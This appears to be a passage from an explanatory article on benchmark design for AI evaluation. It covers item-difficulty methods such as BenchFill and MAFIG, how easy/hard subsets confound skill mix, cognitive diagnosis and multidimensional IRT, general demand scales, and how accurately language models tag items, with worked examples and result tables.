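The filter in step 4 does not select for difficulty either. For each item, it computes the standard deviation of the model's probability for each label across the rounds of training, and uses the largest as the item's score. If the probability of "implies" goes 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.22. The score is close to zero if the model is confident in the same label in every round, whether that label is right or wrong, so the filter tends to discard the model's hardest items along with its easiest.

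Some of the remaining items are hard because their wording is ambiguous. In one, the premise says that violent crime has dropped by almost half, and the hypothesis says that it has not dropped by half. Two workers chose opposite labels, and in such cases the researchers picked one of the two at random. Sugawara and Tsugita seem to have mixed feelings about the method. They list it as a relevant practice in their checklist, but in their main text they cite the same paper when warning that merely collecting items that are hard for systems may mislead.

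### BenchFill: rewriting items to fill a gap

BenchFill, the method that Sun and colleagues use to fill gaps in a benchmark, sets a numerical target. It works as follows:

1. Find the widest stretch of the difficulty scale without any items, and take its midpoint as the target. For a gap from 0.50 to 0.60, the target is 0.55.
2. Retrieve the four items whose difficulties are closest to the target.
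3. Have a language model rewrite each of them into four new items. The model sees the target and up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties, half from below the target and half from above.
4. Discard any new item whose reference answer is wrong, according to another language model, GPT-5.4.
5. Have the benchmark's original pool of 12 language models answer each remaining item repeatedly, and estimate its difficulty from the results.
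6. Add the new items to the collection, and repeat from step 2 until one is within 0.01 of the target or eight rounds have passed.
7. Give the closest item to at least three human experts, who check that it is correct.

Step 5 holds the abilities from the original IRT fit fixed, which places the new item on the existing scale. The difficulty estimate depends only on how often each model answers correctly, so an item with harder reasoning and an item with a confusing sentence get the same difficulty if each model does equally well on both.

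Sun and colleagues filled three gaps in each of eight benchmarks and measured how much the total width of the three largest gaps shrank. For comparison, they had the same language model rewrite randomly chosen items, with the same number of attempts but without the nearby items or the repeated rounds. They also calculated the ideal reduction, which assumes each new item falls exactly at the midpoint of a gap. The table gives the percentage reduction for four of the benchmarks and the average for all eight.

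| Benchmark | Random starting items | BenchFill | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, competition mathematics | 6.9 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| AIME25, competition mathematics | 27.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Gaokao2023en, exam mathematics | 11.5 | 38.9 | 45.5 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 14.9 | 21.1 | 23.4 |
| Average of all eight | 17.5 | 32.7 | 35.1 |

The ideal reduction in the total of the three widest gaps is well below 50%, because other gaps become the largest once the original three are split. If a benchmark's five widest gaps are 0.18, 0.14, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, the top three add up to 0.44. Splitting those three in half leaves 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09 as the largest, which add up to 0.28, a reduction of 36%.

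BenchFill generates up to 128 candidates for each gap and picks the one whose estimated difficulty is closest to the target. The chosen items were on average only 0.005 from their targets, but this probably understates the true distance. Every estimate contains some random error, and the rule favours candidates whose error happens to move the estimate towards the target. Estimates from new answers to the same items would probably be somewhat further from the targets.

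Sun and colleagues also tested whether the new items help to detect improvement. They trained three models to improve around a gap in AIME24, AIME25 or AIME26, and compared their scores before and after training. None of the models' gains was significant on the original 30 items, but all three became significant when one BenchFill item was added.

Most of each gain came from the new item. On AIME25, the average gain was 1.04 points over the original 30 items and 3.73 points with the new item included. The model's success rate on the new item must therefore have risen by 31 × 3.73 − 30 × 1.04 ≈ 84 percentage points. The same calculation gives 72 points for AIME24 and 100 for AIME26. Training clearly raised success on the new items, but one item per benchmark cannot show whether a model also improved on other items of similar difficulty.

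### What the rewriting changed

BenchFill's instructions to the rewriting model include a target difficulty and whether to make the item harder or easier, but do not name a skill. The model can therefore reach the target in any way, and the changes in Sun and colleagues' examples vary quite a lot.

One item asks how many white rooks can join six black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard if each rook may attack only rooks of the other colour. The new version, with seven black rooks on a 9 × 9 board, raised the difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886. Solving it probably takes much the same idea, with a little more to keep track of.

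Another item, from AIME25, draws two perpendicular diameters in a disk and adds 25 random segments, each of which joins points in different quarters. It asks for the expected number of regions. The new version has one diameter and eight chords, each from one half of the circle to the other, and its difficulty fell from 0.750 to 0.674. The reasoning is also simpler. In the original, the chance that two segments cross depends on which quarters their ends are in, while in the new version it is always one half, so the solver doesn't have to work through separate cases.

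The first change may affect only the amount of work, while the second affects the depth of the reasoning, but the difficulty scale treats them alike. The human experts were asked to check correctness, not to describe what each rewrite changed. BenchFill therefore measures how much harder an item became for a pool of models, but not what made it harder.

### Controlling named features

Another approach is to decide in advance which features to change. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (Hwang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes MAFIG, a system that writes a passage and a set of statements about it, and the test-taker must find the true statement. Each of MAFIG's eight levels specifies four features that affect difficulty. One is vocabulary, which ranges from band A (basic) to band C (advanced) of a European scale for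 language learners.

| Level | Vocabulary | Sentences in passage | Words per sentence | Reasoning needed to check the statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5–10 | under 10 | Word matching |
| 2 | A | 5–10 | under 10 | Paraphrase for two, word matching for two |
| 3 | A | 11–20 | under 10 | Same as level 2 |
| 4 | B | 11–20 | 10–15 | Paraphrase for all |
| 5 | B | 11–20 | 10–15 | Inference for two, paraphrase for two |
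| 6 | B | 11–20 | 15–20 | Same as level 5 |
| 7 | C | 21–30 | 15–20 | Inference from one sentence for all |
| 8 | C | 21–30 | 15–20 | Inference across sentences for all |

MAFIG starts with a source document and writes several drafts. Evaluators then measure the features, using ordinary programs for length and vocabulary and a language model for reasoning, and report any that miss their targets. Based on the report, a planning model passes the draft to one of two other models. One replaces words after looking up their levels in a vocabulary list, and the other makes all other changes. This continues until the item meets every requirement or the system reaches its limit of 20 rounds for the passage and 100 for the statements.

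About 92% of MAFIG's items met every requirement. When the same language model, Qwen3-32B, had to write each item in one attempt, none of its items did, and only 2.5% of GPT-5's did. But MAFIG's own evaluators also decided whether an item met the requirements, and they scored only 69 and 71 out of 100 for agreement with reference labels on the two parts of the reasoning feature. So some items that passed probably need a different kind of reasoning from the one their level specifies.

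To check the order of the levels, Hwang and colleagues hired three English instructors. For each method, the instructors chose the harder item in 42 pairs from neighbouring levels and judged how large each difference was. All three agreed with the intended order for 32 of MAFIG's pairs (76%), compared with 24 (57%) for GPT-5 and 18 (43%) for Qwen3-32B when each received the same feature list and wrote the item in one attempt. With only 42 pairs per method, MAFIG's advantage over GPT-5 could be chance, but its advantage over Qwen3-32B is more convincing.

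The evidence for the levels themselves is weaker. Hwang and colleagues started with 16 possible combinations of features and kept those that GPT-5-mini consistently ranked in the expected order. In the later comparison, the model's judgements correlated with the instructors' at only 0.34. No students took the items, so the eight levels are based on expert opinion about difficulty, not on measured failure rates.

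MAFIG's levels show what its designers intended to make harder. Only the reasoning changes from level 1 to 2, 4 to 5 and 7 to 8. Only the passage gets longer from level 2 to 3, and only the sentences get longer from level 5 to 6. The other two steps change several features at once. If the target skill is inference, a system that solves level 5 but fails level 6 may just have trouble with long sentences.

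The instructors' explanations suggest that the features are hard to separate. About 58% mentioned how hard it was to check the statements against the passage, and 45% to 51% mentioned each of vocabulary, sentence structure and passage length. Some mentioned figurative language or the length of the statements, which MAFIG does not control. Hwang and colleagues point out that longer sentences often have more complicated grammar and more sophisticated words, so changing one feature can alter others.

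### Combining named features with measured answers

Of these methods, only MAFIG specifies whether an increase in difficulty should come from reasoning, and only BenchFill measures the increase on a scale fitted to test-takers' answers. A benchmark builder could combine them by writing items at levels 4 and 5, having a pool of models or people answer both sets, and estimating the items' difficulties with their abilities held fixed. If the level 5 items were harder, the extra inference would be the most likely reason.

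The comparison would be stronger if both items used the same passage. MAFIG writes a new passage for each level, even when two items come from the same source document, so the items may differ in content as well as in reasoning. The simplified questions in QA4MRE avoid this problem because they keep the document and the answer. With a fixed passage, a builder would only need to write two sets of statements, one that paraphrases the text and one that requires inference.

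Some uncertainty would remain, because a statement that requires inference usually shares fewer words with the passage. A system that only matches words would therefore do worse on it, even though the system performs no inference. The builder could test such a system on both sets, and keep only pairs whose two statements share about the same number of words with the passage.

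## Why difficulty labels do not show the level of each skill

Few benchmarks contain matched pairs of this kind. Benchmarks that label difficulty usually report one score for easy items and one for hard items. A system can score lower on the hard items because the two subsets test different skills, but a reader who sees the drop will probably conclude that the system's skill weakens as items get harder.

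Suppose a reading test has two kinds of items. Lookup items ask for a fact that the passage states, and numerical items require counting, comparing or arithmetic. The easy subset is 80% lookup and 20% numerical, and the hard subset is 30% lookup and 70% numerical. System A answers 90% of lookup items and 50% of numerical items correctly, whichever subset they come from. Its scores are

easy: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

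hard: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

System B answers 70% of both kinds correctly, so it scores 0.70 on each subset. A scores higher than B on the easy subset but lower on the hard one, because A is worse at numerical items than at lookup items and the hard subset has more numerical items. A therefore appears to weaken as items get harder, although neither kind of item is harder for A in the hard subset than in the easy one.

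A third system, C, gets the same two scores as A, but it is equally good at both skills and does worse on the hard items of each than on the easy ones.

| System | Lookup, easy | Numerical, easy | Lookup, hard | Numerical, hard | Easy score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

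A's developers should work on numerical reasoning, while C's should find out what makes the hard items hard, but neither team can tell from the two subset scores which problem it has. Someone who knew the skill mix of each subset could solve two equations to recover A's skill accuracies of 0.90 and 0.50, but only by assuming that accuracy on each skill is the same in both subsets. The same equations would wrongly give 0.90 and 0.50 for C.

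A common labelling rule can create this kind of split unintentionally. Suppose a builder has equal numbers of lookup and numerical items and puts those that a reference system misses into the hard subset. If the reference system performs like A, it misses 10% of the lookup items and 50% of the numerical ones. The hard subset is then 83% numerical and the easy subset 36%, even if all the numerical items are equally hard. HotpotQA's medium and hard questions were separated by such a rule, and they also differ in their mix of reasoning types.

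### Evidence that difficulty and skill change together

Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) examined this overlap in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, using questions they collected in a uniform way. Crowd workers wrote 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, ranging from children's stories to graduate admission tests. A question-answering model attempted half of the questions as soon as they were written, and workers earned a bonus for each one it got wrong.

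The researchers measured difficulty by the gap between people's accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models. They called a question easy if the gap was at most 20 points and hard if it was at least 40. They then labelled 980 questions by the type of comprehension required. Numerical, spatial or temporal, and logical questions were more common in the hard subset than in the easy one, with or without the bonus for fooling a model. A system that was weak only at arithmetic would therefore do worse on the hard subset, like System A.

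When Sugawara and colleagues measured difficulty by human accuracy alone, no type of question was significantly harder than the others. So the extra difficulty of numerical and logical questions may be specific to the models, which were all versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The evidence about people is weaker, because validators had already agreed with the writer on the labelled questions. People answered 93% of such questions correctly, which leaves little room for differences between types.

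The gap between human and model accuracy is also an odd measure of difficulty. If people and models all miss a question, the gap is zero and the question counts as easy.

The gap had almost no correlation with features of the passage: 0.01 with length, 0.02 with average word frequency and −0.08 with the school grade that a readability formula assigns. Children's stories produced the largest gap of any source, 21 points, compared with 15 for passages from graduate admission tests. Choosing harder passages would therefore not have produced harder questions, at least not from crowd workers.

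Choosing passages by source would have changed the skills tested. Workers wrote more logical questions about technical passages, more questions about place and time for stories, and more questions about the main point or the author's attitude for opinionated texts. A builder who took "easy" items from stories and "hard" ones from admission tests would get two subsets that test different skills but perhaps hardly differ in difficulty.

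If items that the same systems miss need the same skill, measured difficulties might reveal the skills. Rodriguez, Htut and colleagues (2022) tried a similar approach in *Clustering Examples in Multi-Dataset NLP Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They took 24,620 items from five sentiment datasets, in which a system decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. They fitted an IRT model that gives each item several difficulty values, then drew a map that places items with similar values near each other.

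The items grouped by their correct answer, not by dataset as expected. Subject matter also explained little. Hotel reviews were more common among the harder items and food reviews among the easier ones, but the topics overlapped heavily. In a second task, with 63,018 items from eight datasets, the items again grouped more by correct answer than by dataset.

These results reflect the pool of test-takers more than the items. The table of answers came from only seven models, so thousands of items share at most 2⁷ = 128 patterns of right and wrong answers, and the fit cannot separate two items with the same pattern. One of the seven was a baseline that always answered "positive", so its results only record whether each item's correct answer is "positive". A larger and more varied pool might reveal more, but even if the items formed clear groups, someone would still have to read them and decide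 which skill each group needs.

### What a separate result for each skill requires

To show the level of each skill, a benchmark needs items labeled with both a skill and a level within that skill. It also needs enough items for each combination of skill and level.

The usual margin of error for a percentage shows how many items are enough. If a system's true accuracy in a cell is p and the cell has n items, its score will fall within

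1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p about 95% of the time. The margin is widest at p = 0.5. The table shows that margin, along with the number of items in a test of five skills at four levels each.

| Items per cell | Margin at 50% accuracy | Items in the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 200 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 2,000 |
| 135 | ±8 points | 2,700 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 8,000 |

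A test with 2,000 items is larger than many benchmarks, but it still gives rough estimates when each cell has only 100 items. The margin of error is wider for the difference between two cells than for either cell alone, so a system's accuracy at two neighbouring levels has to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Existing benchmarks also don't spread their items evenly over a grid of skills and difficulty levels. Dividing MuSiQue's 405 four-hop development questions evenly among five skills would give 81 questions per skill.

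*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorted 9,523 items from five benchmarks into 100 skills. The average skill had about 139 items, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. But 36 of the skills had fewer than ten items each, and their margin of error is over 30 points. The paper did not divide skills into levels, and doing so would have made the groups even smaller.

Many items also need more than one skill, but a simple grid assigns each item to only one. A question about which of two men lived longer needs lookup and comparison, and perhaps subtraction. If it is placed in the comparison row, a system that fails to find the dates will look bad at comparing. Two families of statistical models handle such items. They also estimate each skill from the answers to every item that needs it, rather than only from the items in one cell.

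### Cognitive diagnosis

Cognitive diagnosis models estimate which skills a test-taker has mastered. They come from educational testing, and they start from a table, the Q-matrix, that lists the skills each item needs:

| Item | Lookup | Comparing | Subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was Theodor Haecker born? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who was born first, Haecker or Watkins? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| How many years older than Haecker was Watkins? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

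In one of the simplest versions, DINA, a test-taker who has all the skills an item needs answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks one or more of those skills answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. If s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a system that can look up and compare but not subtract has success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on the three items. Three skills allow 2³ = 8 patterns of mastery, and fitting the model finds the pattern that best explains each test-taker's answers.

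The table determines what a benchmark builder can learn from the answers. A system that cannot look anything up will do no better than guessing on all three items, so its answers don't show whether it can subtract. To find out, the builder would have to add items that need subtraction but not lookup, such as "What is 1879 minus 1875?"

DINA also treats a skill as something that a test-taker either has or lacks. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with IRT, which places ability on a continuous scale. A yes-or-no result for subtraction is more specific than one score for a whole test, but it doesn't show how hard a subtraction problem the system can solve.

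Experts have usually built the table by hand, which takes a lot of work. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) argues that this step, rather than the statistics, keeps people from using cognitive diagnosis on a large scale. Expert tables are practical in a narrow field such as finance, where *From Scores to Skills* (2025) uses one to evaluate language models. They are much harder to maintain for general benchmarks, which have thousands of items on many subjects and keep changing.

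SkillEval builds the table automatically. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each item needs, which gave 13,276 differently worded skills, and a clustering program merged similar ones into 100 groups. Arda and colleagues used the table and the answers of 3,811 language models to train a small neural network. The network gives each model a mastery value between 0 and 1 for every skill, and each item a difficulty for every skill it needs. By design, higher mastery of a skill can never lower the predicted chance of success.

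As a check, three engineers looked at 780 pairs of an item and an assigned skill, and judged whether the item needs the skill. The majority said yes for 83.6% of them. That is fairly good, but the pairs came only from assignments that the program had made, so the check doesn't measure how often the table leaves out a skill that an item needs.

### IRT with several abilities

The other family extends IRT by giving each test-taker several abilities instead of one. With two abilities, a common form is

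P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b),

where a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each ability. In this form a strong ability makes up for a weak one. If a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 0, a system with abilities 2 and −1 has the same chance of success, 73%, as a system with 0.5 and 0.5.

That suits tasks with two routes to the answer, such as recognising a person by face or by voice. It suits multi-step questions less well, since being excellent at subtraction doesn't help a system that found the wrong dates. For those, the chances of success on each step should be multiplied: P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂). With both difficulties at 0, the system with abilities 2 and −1 now succeeds 24% of the time and the balanced one 39%.

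Without a table of skills, the abilities have no fixed meaning. Replacing θ₁ and θ₂ with their sum and difference, and adjusting the item parameters to match, leaves every prediction unchanged. One run of the program may therefore produce an ability that resembles arithmetic, and the next a blend of arithmetic and vocabulary.

Arda and colleagues repeatedly trained IRTNet, a neural version of IRT with hundreds of abilities, to see how well each ability's values matched across runs. The average correlation was about 0, and it rose to only 0.10 to 0.43, depending on the number of abilities, after they rotated the results of one run to match another as closely as possible. SkillEval's values, which the table ties to named skills, had a correlation of 0.96. *Beyond Scores* (2026) also combines the two families, using a table of the abilities each item needs to guide a fit of IRT with several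 abilities.

Fixing the meaning of the abilities makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Arda and colleagues tested how well each method predicts whether a model will answer an item correctly. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

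| Method | Items used in the fit | New items |
|---|---|---|
| IRT with one ability and discrimination | 0.862 | cannot predict |
| IRTNet, hundreds of abilities | 0.814–0.817 | 0.750–0.754 |
| SkillEval, 100 named skills | 0.817 | 0.722 |

For items used in the fit, a single ability per model predicted answers better than 100 named skills did. This is partly because the single-ability version estimates each item's difficulty directly from the answers to it, while the other two versions estimate it from the item's text. The models may still have more than one skill, but a skill profile does not automatically describe the data better.

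### Rating items on general scales

All these methods estimate abilities from the answers of many test-takers, so the estimates can change when the pool changes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) avoids this by rating the items. Its 18 scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, attention, and knowledge of particular fields. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), that makes 289,944 ratings. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 2,400 hours.

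Each level indicates how many people can answer its items. A group of 10 people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who can answer a level 1 item, and a group of 100 should have the same chance for a level 2 item. This implies that about 26% of people can answer a level 1 item and 3% a level 2 item.

To find a model's level on one scale, the researchers would ideally compare items that differ only on that scale. They add a rating for how hard an item is to guess, which makes 19 dimensions. Filling every combination of six levels on 19 dimensions would take 6¹⁹ items, or about 600 trillion. Items that make just one kind of demand are also rare. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* therefore uses a compromise:

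1. Choose a scale and a level, such as level 3 of quantitative reasoning.
2. Keep the items with a rating of 3 on that scale and no more than 3 on any other.
3. Calculate the share of these items that the model answers correctly.
4. Do the same for the other levels from 1 to 5, and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the five results. The fit also assumes that success would reach zero at an imaginary level 20.
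5. Take the area under the curve as the model's ability on that scale.

For a strong model, the area nearly equals the level at which the model succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level 4 items right, not most of them. The two numbers differ for weak models. If a model succeeds on 62% of items at level 0 and 50% at level 1, and the curve keeps falling as gently, the area is about 1.9, not 1.

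The result comes close to the measure of each skill that the opening example lacks. System A would get one curve for quantitative reasoning, which would show its low accuracy on numerical items whichever subset they came from. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study for general readers, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the tests demand different amounts of reasoning.

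To test the scales, the researchers trained a program to predict from an item's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. The table shows the average AUC over 15 models. For the second column, the training data included other items from the same tasks, and for the last, it included nothing from the same benchmark.

| Ratings that the program could use | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
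|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except unusualness, length and guessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 ratings predict success much better than a single difficulty rating. On new benchmarks, where general scales should be most useful, the advantage falls from 0.109 to 0.048. Microsoft's summary reports that the method predicts the success of models like GPT-4o with about 88% accuracy. That figure probably comes from the AUC of 0.881 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUC is not the share of correct predictions.

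Ratings of how unusual, long and guessable an item is give an AUC of 0.742 on their own, although these features have little to do with the skill the item targets. The researchers conclude that popular benchmarks contain many demands their builders did not intend.

A simpler test used no training. The researchers applied σ to the difference between the model's ability and the item's demand on each scale, then averaged the results. An average that gives extra weight to the scales where the model falls short predicted success better than an ordinary average (0.757 against 0.741). This fits the idea that strength in one skill only partly makes up for weakness in another.

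The compromise in step 2 is also the method's main weakness. An item rated 3 for quantitative reasoning may also be rated 3 for scientific knowledge. If the two demands usually occur together, a model that lacks the knowledge will have a falling curve for quantitative reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the curves depend on which demands occur together in their collection, so a different choice of benchmarks could change a model's profile even if the model stayed the same.

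Some scales also have too few demanding items. For spatial and physical reasoning, models' success did not fall as the rating rose, even on items that mainly required such reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the small number of these items in the benchmarks.

Finally, the levels were linked to people only by a rule of thumb, since nobody measured how many people could answer each item. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to correct this by collecting items with known human success rates and using them to reset the levels.

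### Whether language models can tag the items

Every method that reports separate skills depends on people or models tagging items accurately. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of human raters, at 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.74.

Agreement is lower when the tags describe how a reader gets from the passage to the answer. Hwang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, had three experts label 776 items, each a passage with a statement to check against it. The experts labelled two features:

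- Evidence scope is whether the reader needs one sentence or several, or whether the passage doesn't settle the matter.
- Transformation level is how far the statement departs from the wording of the passage. It runs from word matching through paraphrase to inference, and a finer version with five levels also records whether the statement changes the order of the words.

Eight language models then labelled the same items. The table gives each model's F1 score averaged over the labels, where 100 means every label is right.

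| Feature | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | 74.8 | 87.0 |
| Transformation, three levels | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Transformation, five levels | 61.3 | 83.0 |

The experts' figures are probably too high, because they compare the experts' first labels with final labels that came from the same people. The models' figures are also inflated, because each is the best result from many combinations of model and instructions. Mistral-24B reached 82.0 for the three-level version without examples, but 63.0 when the same procedure included one example.

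Models often solved an item without recognising what it required. In one passage, Love asks Sadness for a lift, and the next sentence is a reply from someone who needs to be alone. The statement to check is that Sadness wanted to stay alone. A reader needs both sentences, because only the first shows who is replying. GPT-4o used both in its explanation but labelled the item as needing only one. Models generally picked fewer evidence sentences than the experts did, and they were poor at counting them. A model that overlooks an evidence sentence will also undercount the hops.

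Qwen3-32B labelled both features less accurately when it could reason at length before answering than when this ability was switched off.

Wrong tags make the differences in a skill profile look smaller than they are. Suppose a test has equal numbers of lookup and numerical items, and a tagger mislabels 20% of each as the other. If System A answers 90% of lookup items and 50% of numerical items correctly, its accuracy will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 on items tagged as lookup and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 on items tagged as numerical. The measured difference is then 24 points instead of 40. Adding items narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct this bias.

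Asking the same model again doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model rated documents on three scales from 0 to 5, and its ratings agreed almost perfectly across five passes. The paper points out that this shows only that the ratings are consistent, not that they measure what they should. A benchmark builder needs people to check a sample of items for both wrong and missing tags.

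Even accurate tags may not predict difficulty. Hwang and colleagues warn that an item requiring inference from several sentences may be easier than a paraphrase item with a more complicated passage. In the earlier *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had GPT-4 rate items on features such as negation, vocabulary and reasoning, then used these ratings to predict the share of language models that would fail each item. The ratings explained 68% to 83% of the variation on tasks from MMLU, but on questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, the predictions were less accurate than assuming average difficulty for every item.

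### When coarse labels are enough

Since skill profiles need many items and careful tagging, there is a reasonable case for keeping one or two coarse difficulty labels. These take almost no work and don't require agreement on a list of skills. SkillEval's list has 100 skills because Arda and colleagues chose that number from options between 50 and 500, and another choice would have given each model a different profile.

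Coarse labels also make it easier to compare systems over time. Researchers can compare a new model's result on the ARC Challenge Set with one from 2018 because the questions and their labels have stayed the same. If a language model assigns a benchmark's skill tags, switching to a newer tagger may change a system's skill profile even though the system has not changed.

Coarse labels are often good enough for ranking systems. A system that is better than another at every skill will rank higher whatever the mix of items. The mix of skills, like the mix of easy and hard items, affects the ranking only when each system is better at something. For example, system A ranks above system B if more than half of the items are lookup items, and below it if fewer than half are. Someone choosing a system for a particular job could therefore still use a single score if the test has about the same mix of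 skills as the job.

Neither this score nor the easy and hard scores would show what A needs to improve. A benchmark builder can partly fix this without a full grid by tagging each item with its main skill and reweighting the hard subset to match the easy one. With 80% lookup and 20% numerical items in both subsets, A scores 0.82 on each, so its score no longer drops. C still falls from 0.82 to 0.62, because it is less accurate on hard items than on easy ones that test the same skills.

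Reweighting needs far fewer items than a grid of five skills and four levels. If the hard subset has 500 items, 150 of them are lookup items, enough to measure A's accuracy on them to within about five points. Reweighting works only if the tags are accurate. It also compares just two levels, and the gap between them may differ from skill to skill.
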